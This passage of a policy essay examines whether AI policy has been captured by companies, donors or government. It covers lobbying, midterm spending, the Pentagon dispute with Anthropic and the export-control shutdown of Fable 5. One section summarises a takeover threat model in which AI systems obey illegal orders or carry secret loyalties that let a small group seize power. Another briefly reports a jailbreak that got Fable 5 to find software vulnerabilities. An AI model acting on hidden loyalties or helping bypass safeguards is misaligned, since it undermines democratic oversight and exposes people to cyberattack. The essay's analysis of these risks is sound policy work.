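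They accept that their test may miss real cases, but believe false diagnoses are far more common. Companies rarely publish their intentions, so failing to prove capture under such a strict test is only slight evidence that it didn't happen. How much proof is needed also depends on what it will be used for. Critics who want to abolish an agency because industry has captured it should have to meet the full standard. A legislature designing a new agency needs much less proof, because it can guard against capture without accusing anyone.

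### Weak and strong capture

Even proven capture doesn't automatically justify repealing a regulation. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the regulation still does more good than harm, and strong if the public would be better off without it. The harm includes both the regulation's cost and the loss from capture.

Suppose an AI rule costs $2 billion a year and would remove an expected loss of $10 billion a year if it worked. As in the earlier example, it works only if five steps all succeed, and each has an 80% chance of success. Now suppose that companies weaken the step at which officials judge how serious a danger is.

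| Reliability of officials' judgement | Chance that the rule works | Expected benefit ($ billion) | Benefit minus cost ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% (no capture) | 33% | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 60% | 25% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 4% | 0.4 | −1.6 |

At 60% the capture is weak and the rule is still worth having, but at 10% it's strong, even though the companies have interfered with only one of five steps. A safety rule can therefore become useless even if the industry controls little of the agency.

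Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare. Their evidence comes mostly from established American agencies, so it is only a rough guide to a new regulator that depends heavily on a few companies for information.

Comparing a captured rule only with no rule can also make it look better than it is. Olney wrote in his letter that the railway commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". If a weak AI law removes the pressure for a better one, it should be compared with that better law too.

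### What capture is not

A regulator of a complicated technology has to get information from the people who build it. This consultation can look like capture, because regulators and companies meet often and the final rule reflects what the companies said. Moss and Carpenter cite work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty showing that such a regulator may favour industry even while trying to serve the public, and that the resulting regulation can still be better than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. Suspicion is more reasonable when the regulator hears only from companies and doesn't try to check what they say.

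Honest error is harder to rule out. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators relaxed many rules in ways that banks wanted. They could cite respected economists, some of them Nobel laureates, who thought free financial markets would serve the public. Kwak is sceptical that the crisis was just bad luck, but he points out that a bad outcome doesn't prove a policy was bad given what people knew at the time. The test is whether officials ignored good evidence they had against the policy, and whether the industry contributed to that.

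Some rules favour large firms even if nobody planned it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives Sam Peltzman's examples of drug approval and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010. Both impose high fixed costs, which large companies can bear more easily, and many small banks closed or sold up after Dodd-Frank. A $10 million compliance programme would take 10% of a company's revenue if that revenue is $100 million, and 0.1% if it is $10 billion. To call this capture, a critic would need to show that a cheaper rule would have been about as safe and that large firms worked to prevent it. By contrast, California's SB 53 exempts smaller developers from its main duties.

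Political misuse of regulation starts with officeholders, who use their power to reward friends, punish critics or strengthen themselves. The industry may be the victim. The two problems overlap when a company pays a politician to go after its rivals, but they can also pull a regulator in different directions. Research that Moss and Carpenter describe found that political appointees changed how strictly the US mine safety agency enforced its rules, apart from any influence from mining companies. A critic who saw only lax enforcement might have wrongly blamed the mining companies.

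### A firm that wants rules it already meets

In the 1980s, American textile companies had to meet a standard for protecting workers from cotton dust. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that once the large firms had complied, they stopped asking for changes to the standard. He presumed they liked that it made entering the market expensive for new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that the standard could have lasted because American regulations are hard to change or because the public supported it.

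If Viscusi was right about the motive, the firms were bootleggers. But it still wouldn't be capture if the standard was worth what it cost, because policy would not have moved away from the public interest.

An AI developer that lobbies for safety rules it already follows is in the same position. In the earlier example of two competing firms, a law that made both slow down would leave each $1 billion better off and everyone else safer. Both a purely selfish firm and one that cared only about safety would lobby for it.

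A firm's lobbying becomes capture when it secures a policy that helps the firm and harms the public. For instance, a developer with an expensive testing laboratory might persuade legislators to require every company to own one, even though a shared laboratory would test smaller companies' models just as well. If the developer knew a shared laboratory would work and opposed it to keep rivals out, this would meet all three parts of the test.

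### An industry that wants no rules

Stigler was mostly worried about industries that acquire regulation. Carpenter and Moss think today's industries more often try to weaken or remove it, which they call corrosive capture. An industry can do this by getting a law repealed, persuading an agency not to enforce it, or moving authority to a more lenient regulator.

Preemption can serve the same purpose. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, received more than 2,700 comments when it proposed broader preemption in 2003. Most of the comments that weren't form letters opposed it, but the agency kept the core of its plan. Kwak still doesn't consider capture proven, because a single national rule could plausibly have made credit cheaper.

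Carpenter and Moss are more suspicious when an agency weakens a law than when elected legislators do, since voters can hold legislators to account. Defeating a bill before it becomes law could also count as capture, because they measure weakness partly against what the public interest would require. But that makes the accusation depend on whether the public needed the bill. Even with proof that a company blocked an AI safety bill, people who think AI could soon cause a catastrophe will see the company as corrupting policy, while those who think the danger is remote will see it as preventing a mistake.

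The remedy also depends on the kind of capture. If an industry has obtained a harmful rule, repealing the rule takes away what the industry gained. If corrosive capture has left a regulator too weak to be useful, the remedy is to replace it with a stronger one, because abolishing it would give the industry the rest of what it wanted.

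## Have companies, donors and experts captured AI policy?

Each side of the AI debate accuses the other of capturing policy. Critics of the industry think AI companies have used money, access and expertise to keep the rules weak. Critics of the safety movement think advocates, their donors and safety-minded companies such as Anthropic exaggerate the danger to win rules that would shut out smaller rivals and open-weight models.

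A shorter version of Carpenter and Moss's test works for both accusations. Policy must have moved away from the public interest, and the accused must have done enough to have caused a good part of the move. Policy on catastrophic risk has moved away from the public interest if the public ended up with a rule that does less good, on balance, than another one legislators could have passed. People who disagree about the danger will disagree about whether that happened. Causation is less a matter of opinion, but the evidence for it is harder to find.

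### What policy experts saw in 2024

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews with people who work on AI policy, including congressional staff, academics and think tank researchers. They didn't contact anyone who was then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the interviewees a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most for AI.

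| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings, host dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or direct research that policymakers may rely on | 10 |
| Information management | Choose what to reveal about their models | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
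| Media capture | Influence what journalists report | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give to campaigns or offer officials favours | 4 |

These numbers measure how many experts thought a channel was important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They worried that it could happen, and mostly expected the result to be weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, and two doubted it. One said barriers to entry hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

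The interviewees also named 14 goals for AI regulation, so they would probably have disagreed about what counts as a move away from the public interest.

The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before any American state had a law on frontier AI. Some of the experts feared that companies' voluntary practices, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, would set the agenda for regulation. California, New York and Illinois later built their laws around safety frameworks that the companies write themselves. This is good evidence that companies set the agenda, but weaker evidence of capture, because legislators had an innocent reason to start with something companies were already doing and that would add little burden if required. It would be capture if companies had used their frameworks to block a better law that could otherwise have passed.

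### What a count of news stories can show

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, reach a much harsher conclusion and call the industry's influence an emergency. They listed 27 "capture mechanisms", ranging from bribery and lobbying to hyping technology and "playing victim", and looked for them in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of these in a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Two people labelled each article separately, then resolved their disagreements through discussion. The final count was 249 instances of the mechanisms.

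The two readers often disagreed at first. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Discussion can fix careless mistakes, but so much disagreement suggests that another team might have reached quite different counts.

The choice of articles also had a large effect. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum but only 3% of the Reuters stories. Even the Reuters stories weren't typical of AI news, because the team kept only those with words such as "openai", "antitrust" or "regulat" in the headline and then picked the relevant ones by hand. So although 64 of the 75 contained at least one mechanism, we can't infer that companies influence 85% of AI policy.

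A bigger problem is that an instance counts even if it had no effect on policy. An executive's complaint that regulation stifles innovation is counted even if every legislator ignores it. The complaint may also be true, as the history of drug approval suggests it sometimes is. But the count probably misses some of the most effective lobbying, because journalists rarely see private meetings. Counting articles also can't show what a law would have looked like without the industry's involvement. Birhane and colleagues accept that their results don't show whether the mechanisms changed any regulation.

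The articles described ten cases of prominent people moving between government and industry. In four of them, an official still owned a stake in a company while in office. Those four are conflicts of interest, but each would need to be investigated to find out whether the official changed a rule.

### Lobbying in Washington

AI companies' spending on lobbying is rising quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, reports that in the first half of the year Anthropic spent $3.53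 million, almost triple its earlier spending, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million. Google spent around $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much the same as in previous years.

Only part of this money concerns catastrophic risk. The companies also lobby about data centres, government contracts and other business, and they don't all want the same rules. Fortune (2026) reports that by late June, political groups that favour AI safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections, while groups that favour lighter regulation had spent $22 million. An advocate quoted by POGO was therefore wrong, at least about campaign money, to say that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

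The evidence from Congress is mixed. Much of the industry had supported a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop it. That vote is hard to reconcile with a captured Congress. But Congress also hasn't passed any binding rules for frontier models, which is what companies opposed to regulation would want. One would expect the same from a divided legislature with at least 99 AI bills before it and members who honestly disagree about the danger.

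In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), Campaign Legal Center sees clearer success for the industry with the White House. The group, which wants limits on political spending, argues that the industry's donations around Trump's return to office produced clear "returns" in influence over policy. But the Republican platform had promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, months before companies could give to Trump's inauguration. The donations may have bought access, and perhaps a say in what replaced the order, but they didn't create the administration's dislike of AI rules.

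### Money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, fought over AI in 2026. The figures in the table come from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it wants | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
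| Major backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Anthropic |
| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept out a candidate it opposed without doing much to change the seat's politics. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total for the race, $21.3 million, which would still be 42% of what the two networks spent on all the primaries.

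After that the networks became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The largest amount spent on such a race was $4.8 million, from groups linked to Leading the Future, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost.

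Of the first 28 candidates Leading the Future backed, 25 won their primaries, according to a page from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. But a group can get a record like that by backing people who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that crypto and AI groups together spent $250 million, and that most of the money spent where it could have made a difference went to losing candidates. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

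The money may have had influence despite the defeats. A donation to a safe candidate may buy a friendly hearing later, and a legislator considering a bill like Bores's now knows that it could attract $8 million in hostile advertising. If that threat works, it will mainly deter legislators from introducing bills, and bills that are never introduced can't be counted. The threat didn't stop Illinois from enacting mandatory audits the month after Bores lost.

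The results also don't show that voters want rules on catastrophic risk. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes data centres as one of the campaign's main issues. People can see a data centre and may blame it for their electricity bills. The details of a safety law get much less attention, and under Stigler's theory, lobbying should work best where public attention is low.

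### Europe's AI Act and the delay

The best-documented lobbying took place in Europe. One expert in the study by Wei and colleagues said 77% of the registered meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023 were with industry. Other experts described attempts to widen the AI Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced.

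Companies sometimes asked officials for less regulation than they appeared to support in public. In 2023, while Altman was touring the world calling for AI regulation, Time magazine published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials the year before. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, then its best-known language model, was not a high-risk system in itself. The EU's final AI Act doesn't treat general-purpose models as automatically high-risk.

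Mistral, a French AI company, sought an exemption in the EU AI Act. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who had become a shareholder and adviser to the company, lobbied for it. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct. The proposal failed, but the final Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

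Attempts to weaken the law are documented, and the result was weaker than some legislators wanted. That comes closer to proof of capture than anything in the American record, but there is no evidence that the lobbying decided the outcome. France had its own reasons to protect a national champion and might have done so without a former minister's encouragement.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the European Commission for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act. The Commission refused at first, but that November it proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses, and the delay became law in 2026. Birhane and colleagues see this kind of "simplification" as the Commission uncritically adopting the industry's position.

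The Commission reasonably gave the unfinished technical standards as one reason for the delay, but industry employees help to write those standards. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suspected that some companies were deliberately slowing the work down. That suspicion is unconfirmed, but if it were true, the companies would have created the excuse for the delay, and the case would meet Carpenter and Moss's requirement of intent.

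The delay matters less for catastrophic risk than it might seem, because the postponed rules cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The companies had also wanted to pause the duties for general-purpose models, including those for the most advanced models, but these duties stayed on schedule.

### The charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, described his fear of AI.

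Dario Amodei replied a week later. He pointed out that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main duties. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also said that Anthropic would have preferred a federal standard.

Amodei has the better argument about the law's effect. SB 53's transparency duties and modest penalties won't keep a serious competitor out of the market. When California was considering the tougher SB 1047 in 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to remove the state's power to act against a developer before any harm had occurred, and they largely agreed. A company trying to burden its rivals with regulation would be unlikely to ask for that. If anything, the episode supports the opposite accusation, that companies weaken safety laws.

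The fear seems to be sincere, too. In 2016, five years before he helped found Anthropic, Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on accidents in AI systems. But a sincere company can still profit from regulation, which would make it both Baptist and bootlegger in Yandle's terms.

A former congressional staffer in the study by Wei and colleagues made a more careful version of Sacks's charge. The staffer thought large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to pay for it too. Anthropic published a safety framework two years before SB 53 required one, so the law probably cost it less than it cost companies with weaker procedures. By the standard set out earlier, this is capture only if the requirement isn't worth its cost. Publishing a framework is cheap for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, so the requirement doesn't have to prevent much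 harm to be worthwhile.

Anthropic's political spending deserves more suspicion than its support for SB 53. Citation Needed's *Public First* describes Anthropic as the chief funder of the Public First network and notes that the nonprofit at the network's centre doesn't have to disclose its donors. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave the nonprofit millions of dollars on condition that none of it went to elections. That condition has limited force, because Anthropic's money can cover other work and free up other donors' money for campaigns. In 2026 Anthropic also circulated its own draft of a federal AI bill, which safety advocates considered too weak. Anthropic is working hard to shape the rules that will apply to it, but nobody has yet shown that it obtained a rule that made the public worse off.

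### Safety advocates and their donors

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies Yandle's theory to the wider safety movement and casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. That role doesn't imply that the advocates are dishonest, but the theory also requires a bootlegger who gains from the rules.

The evidence about donors is more concrete. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding a programme that placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Politico later reported that people at RAND, a research institute that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft Biden's executive order on AI.

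This is stronger evidence of influence over a particular policy than critics of the industry have for most of their examples. But the order's main requirement for frontier developers was to report very large training runs and their safety test results to the government. The reporting threshold was so high that probably no existing model had reached it, so the order shut nobody out. Trump revoked it in January 2025. The donors may well have changed policy, but there's little sign that the change was against the public interest.

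Companies also pay for government staff. Wei and colleagues describe industry-funded positions for technical experts in Congress, and one interviewee thought that having such experts in an office made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. Anyone who objects to a foundation's fellows should also object to industry-funded experts. Research on capture calls for the same caution. Wei worked at RAND, and Birhane's laboratory receives money from foundations linked to the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, who has often funded critics of large technology companies. In both cases the funding is a reason to check the methods, and both studies describe them in enough detail for readers to do so.

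Thomas Metcalf's paper *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect capture. Dickinson cites it for the point that AI changes quickly, companies know far more than regulators, and a few firms control most of the resources. All three clearly hold for frontier AI, and they make capture more likely. But a regulator that depends on companies for information could end up with either rules that are too weak or rules that only the largest firms can afford to follow. Metcalf's argument is a good reason to build safeguards into a new agency, but it can't show that anyone has already captured AI policy.

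The main problem with the accusation that safety advocates have shut out rivals is that the rules in question, such as licensing, mostly don't exist. The American state laws have no special ban on open-weight models, and Europe treats many of them more leniently than closed ones. Some advocates want stricter rules that could hurt open-weight developers badly. For instance, a requirement that safeguards survive tampering would be much harder to meet for a model that anyone can alter. But the ability to alter the model also makes it more dangerous in the wrong hands, so the extra burden alone wouldn't be a sign of capture.

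## When the government misuses the power to regulate

Officials can use regulation for their own ends without any help from industry. Anyone with the legal power to stop a dangerous AI model could also use it to punish a critic, favour a friendly company or keep the strongest systems for the government. The more effective the power is against dangerous models, the more tempting it is to misuse. A $1 million fine wouldn't silence a trillion-dollar company, but the threat of losing its main product overnight might.

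Keeping industry out of the regulator doesn't stop the government from misusing it. Companies that capture a regulator often want it weak, but an official who wants to use it to reward and punish companies needs it to be strong.

### How AI could help a small group seize power

The worst misuse would be to take or hold power unlawfully. Tom Davidson and two co-authors (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, seize control of an established democracy, because AI systems could replace the people whose refusal might defeat a coup today. Davidson's team describes three dangers:

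- A leader could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey the leader even when the orders are illegal.
- Someone who controls a model's training could give it a secret loyalty, which it might pass on to the models it helps to build.
- A small group could have much better AI than everyone else and use it to plan a coup, break into computers or develop weapons.

Suppose a coup needs 20 key people to cooperate, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If one refusal is enough to stop it, the coup succeeds about 12% of the time. If AI systems that never refuse replace 15 of the 20, that rises to about 59%. These numbers are only illustrative, and real refusals aren't independent, because people tend to join the side they expect to win.

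Regulation could reduce these dangers or increase them. Officials who decide which organizations get a new model, and when, could give their allies a head start. But inspectors might discover a secret loyalty that a company's leaders had put into a model. Davidson's team worries about company executives as well as heads of state, so leaving AI companies unregulated wouldn't remove the risk.

The evidence for these claims is mostly argument and forecasts. Today's models can't run an army, but governments are already deciding what military AI may do and who can refuse to supply it.

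### The Pentagon dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

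Surveillance and the use of force are two of the jobs in which human refusal has mattered most, so this dispute bears directly on the argument about coups. But Anthropic's restrictions were a weak safeguard because they existed only in a contract, and the company could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used its models.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that might spy or commit sabotage. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its models without the restrictions. The two threats were inconsistent, because one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

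Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation, which no American company had received before, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if unrelated to the military.

The Pentagon relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. By then the government had backed away from its main technical argument, that Anthropic had a back door into models it had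 already delivered. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust the company, partly because of the company's criticism in the press. The Pentagon had also kept negotiating with Anthropic immediately after announcing the ban, telling it that "we are very close here".

A month later a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

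Katsas's concern resembles the fear of secret loyalties, except that here the company is the suspect. An army shouldn't depend on software that a private supplier might sabotage. But the Pentagon could have bought from someone else, as Anthropic's lawyer argued in court, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer replied that it had needed to act quickly. That might justify removing Claude from military systems, but it hardly explains why a contractor couldn't use Claude for unrelated work.

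### A review that companies could decline

In May 2026, the White House was considering a review of powerful AI models before release, and Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to drug approval. The White House planned a 90-day review but shortened it after industry leaders objected, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

Trump signed the resulting order, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers can then choose to do two things:

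- give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model;
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that developers could decline to take part and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. This disclaimer covers only that section, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law. Another clause prevents anyone from using the order to sue the government. An agency that found a way to block a model under an older law could therefore do so without breaching the order, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

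### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to have a licence to let any foreign national use either model, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the department threatened prosecution in the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone.

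Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and had used it to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but it also develops its own AI models, so its motives are hard to judge.

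David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public account of the government's side. The table compares his account, as reported in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), with Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

| | Government's account | Anthropic's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the jailbreak did | Made a cyber weapon operable | Found a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find |
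| What led to the order | Officials asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model, and it refused | Officials gave only verbal evidence, and the letter gave no details |
| Whether the order was justified | Yes, as a last resort against a company that put its product before safety | No, because the same standard would stop nearly all new releases |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how an attacker could exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but they are more specific than anything the government published.

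The government had some reason to worry. Britain's AI Security Institute had said on June 9 that it got harmful answers out of Fable 5 within a few hours. After two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a harmful task. Asking Anthropic to fix the problem was also reasonable, since the company was able to train a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, and users had access again by July 1. But every customer had lost the model for every purpose, and the quick fix suggests that a deadline or a temporary limit on cybersecurity work might have been enough.

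Commerce lifted the order on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power for testing.

Most of these are sensible safety measures, but the way the government got them is worrying. It had turned off a company's best product and could set the conditions for turning it back on, and no statute limited what it could ask for. An official could use the same method to demand that a model stop criticizing the president.

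### Whether the law allowed it

Export controls normally restrict sending weapons, chips and other sensitive technology abroad, but giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a confidential "is informed" letter, without consulting the public. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce often uses such letters to restrict chip exports to China, but had never sent one as broad as the Anthropic directive.

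Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two main problems with the order. The Commerce Department cited a rule about military intelligence in specific countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. It is also doubtful that using a model counts as receiving its technology, since a user gets answers but never sees the model's parameters or code. In past guidance, the department treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and said that merely having potential access to a technology was not a "release" of it.

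Commerce could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But people can also reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, and the rules for foreigners inside the United States exempt that version anyway.

Rozenshtein considers the authority plausible but unsettled. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, so a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This reading would support a ban on certain answers more easily than a ban on the whole model. He also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of American technology, which would have been unnecessary if the law already clearly covered it.

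The administration had weakened its position in May 2025 by rescinding a Biden-era rule that put model parameters on the list of controlled items. Even that rule would have fit this case poorly, because Fable 5's parameters never left Anthropic's servers when customers used it.

On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the order. It argued that Congress had never given the executive branch such a power, and that losing the model threatened its business. Commerce lifted the order a week later.

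### From a voluntary review to unpublished approval

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 widely on June 26. Instead it gave the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman said the government had asked for the limit, which he called bad news. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

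By mid-July the government was also approving the lists of organizations that got early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's cybersecurity models, according to anonymous sources from CNBC cited in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The companies had previously chosen these partners themselves. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

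The administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing frontier models in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government now controls releases in practice, without authority from Congress. The centre, a liberal think tank, imagines the administration naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart. It gives no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out if it did, because the framework is secret. Conner (2026), who also wrote the centre's article, noted in *The Many Open Questions* in October that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered.

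The White House's denial is technically correct, since the executive order requires nothing of developers. Companies may also have good reasons to cooperate, such as getting expert help with testing. But a scheme is voluntary only if a company can refuse without being punished. By Sacks's own account, Anthropic refused a request to fix or withdraw a model, and the government then forced it to take the model offline. OpenAI received its request two weeks later and almost certainly knew that refusing could have the same result.

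This system is weaker than formal licensing in one respect, because a company willing to go to court might still win. It's worse in another, because the public can't check whether the government treats companies alike. An applicant for a drug licence knows which agency will decide, what evidence it needs and how to challenge a refusal. An AI developer dealing with this system may know some of that privately.

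### Too much power, or too few rules

One possible lesson is that government shouldn't be able to block AI models at all, because legislators who create that power can't choose who will hold it in ten years. Winter and Bullock note in *Radical Optionality* that libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer oppose most regulation of AI. The R Street Institute doesn't go that far, but warns that the export order is now a tool any future administration could use against any developer.

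Jailbreaks make this worry more serious. Anthropic thinks no developer can currently make a model impossible to jailbreak. If it's right, an official who wants to block a particular company's model can always find a technical excuse. The excuse might be true, which would make the misuse very hard to prove.

The risk of a coup could also outweigh the benefits of regulation. In an earlier example, a rule that worked a third of the time reduced the expected loss from catastrophes by $3.3 billion a year. Suppose a coup would be as bad as losing $10 trillion. The rule would then do more harm than good if it raised the yearly chance of a coup by more than 0.033 percentage points. Someone who supports regulation because of a 0.1% chance of catastrophe can't dismiss a risk of that size as too small to matter. But the same reasoning could favour regulation if outside inspection made a coup by a company's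 executives less likely.

Others blame the lack of rules. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that even a sound technical case needed a proper process. In June the government had no law written for the purpose, no published standard for when a jailbreak justified a shutdown, and no independent check of Amazon's claims. Rasser thinks the result was already close to regulatory capture, because one company's private report led the government to shut down another company's product. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by a supporter of AI oversight, criticizes the administration for choosing the fastest and least accountable power it had.

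Days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei had called for a statute that would let the government block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protections against political favouritism. Anthropic has an obvious interest in those protections, and it had lobbied against a similar power in California's SB 1047.

I think the evidence from June favors a statute. The United States had no licensing law for AI, yet the government took two models offline by stretching an export law written for other purposes. Refusing to pass a licensing law such as the proposed MONITOR Act therefore wouldn't stop the government from doing this again. Denying it that power would also require Congress to narrow the export laws, and probably the government's purchasing powers.

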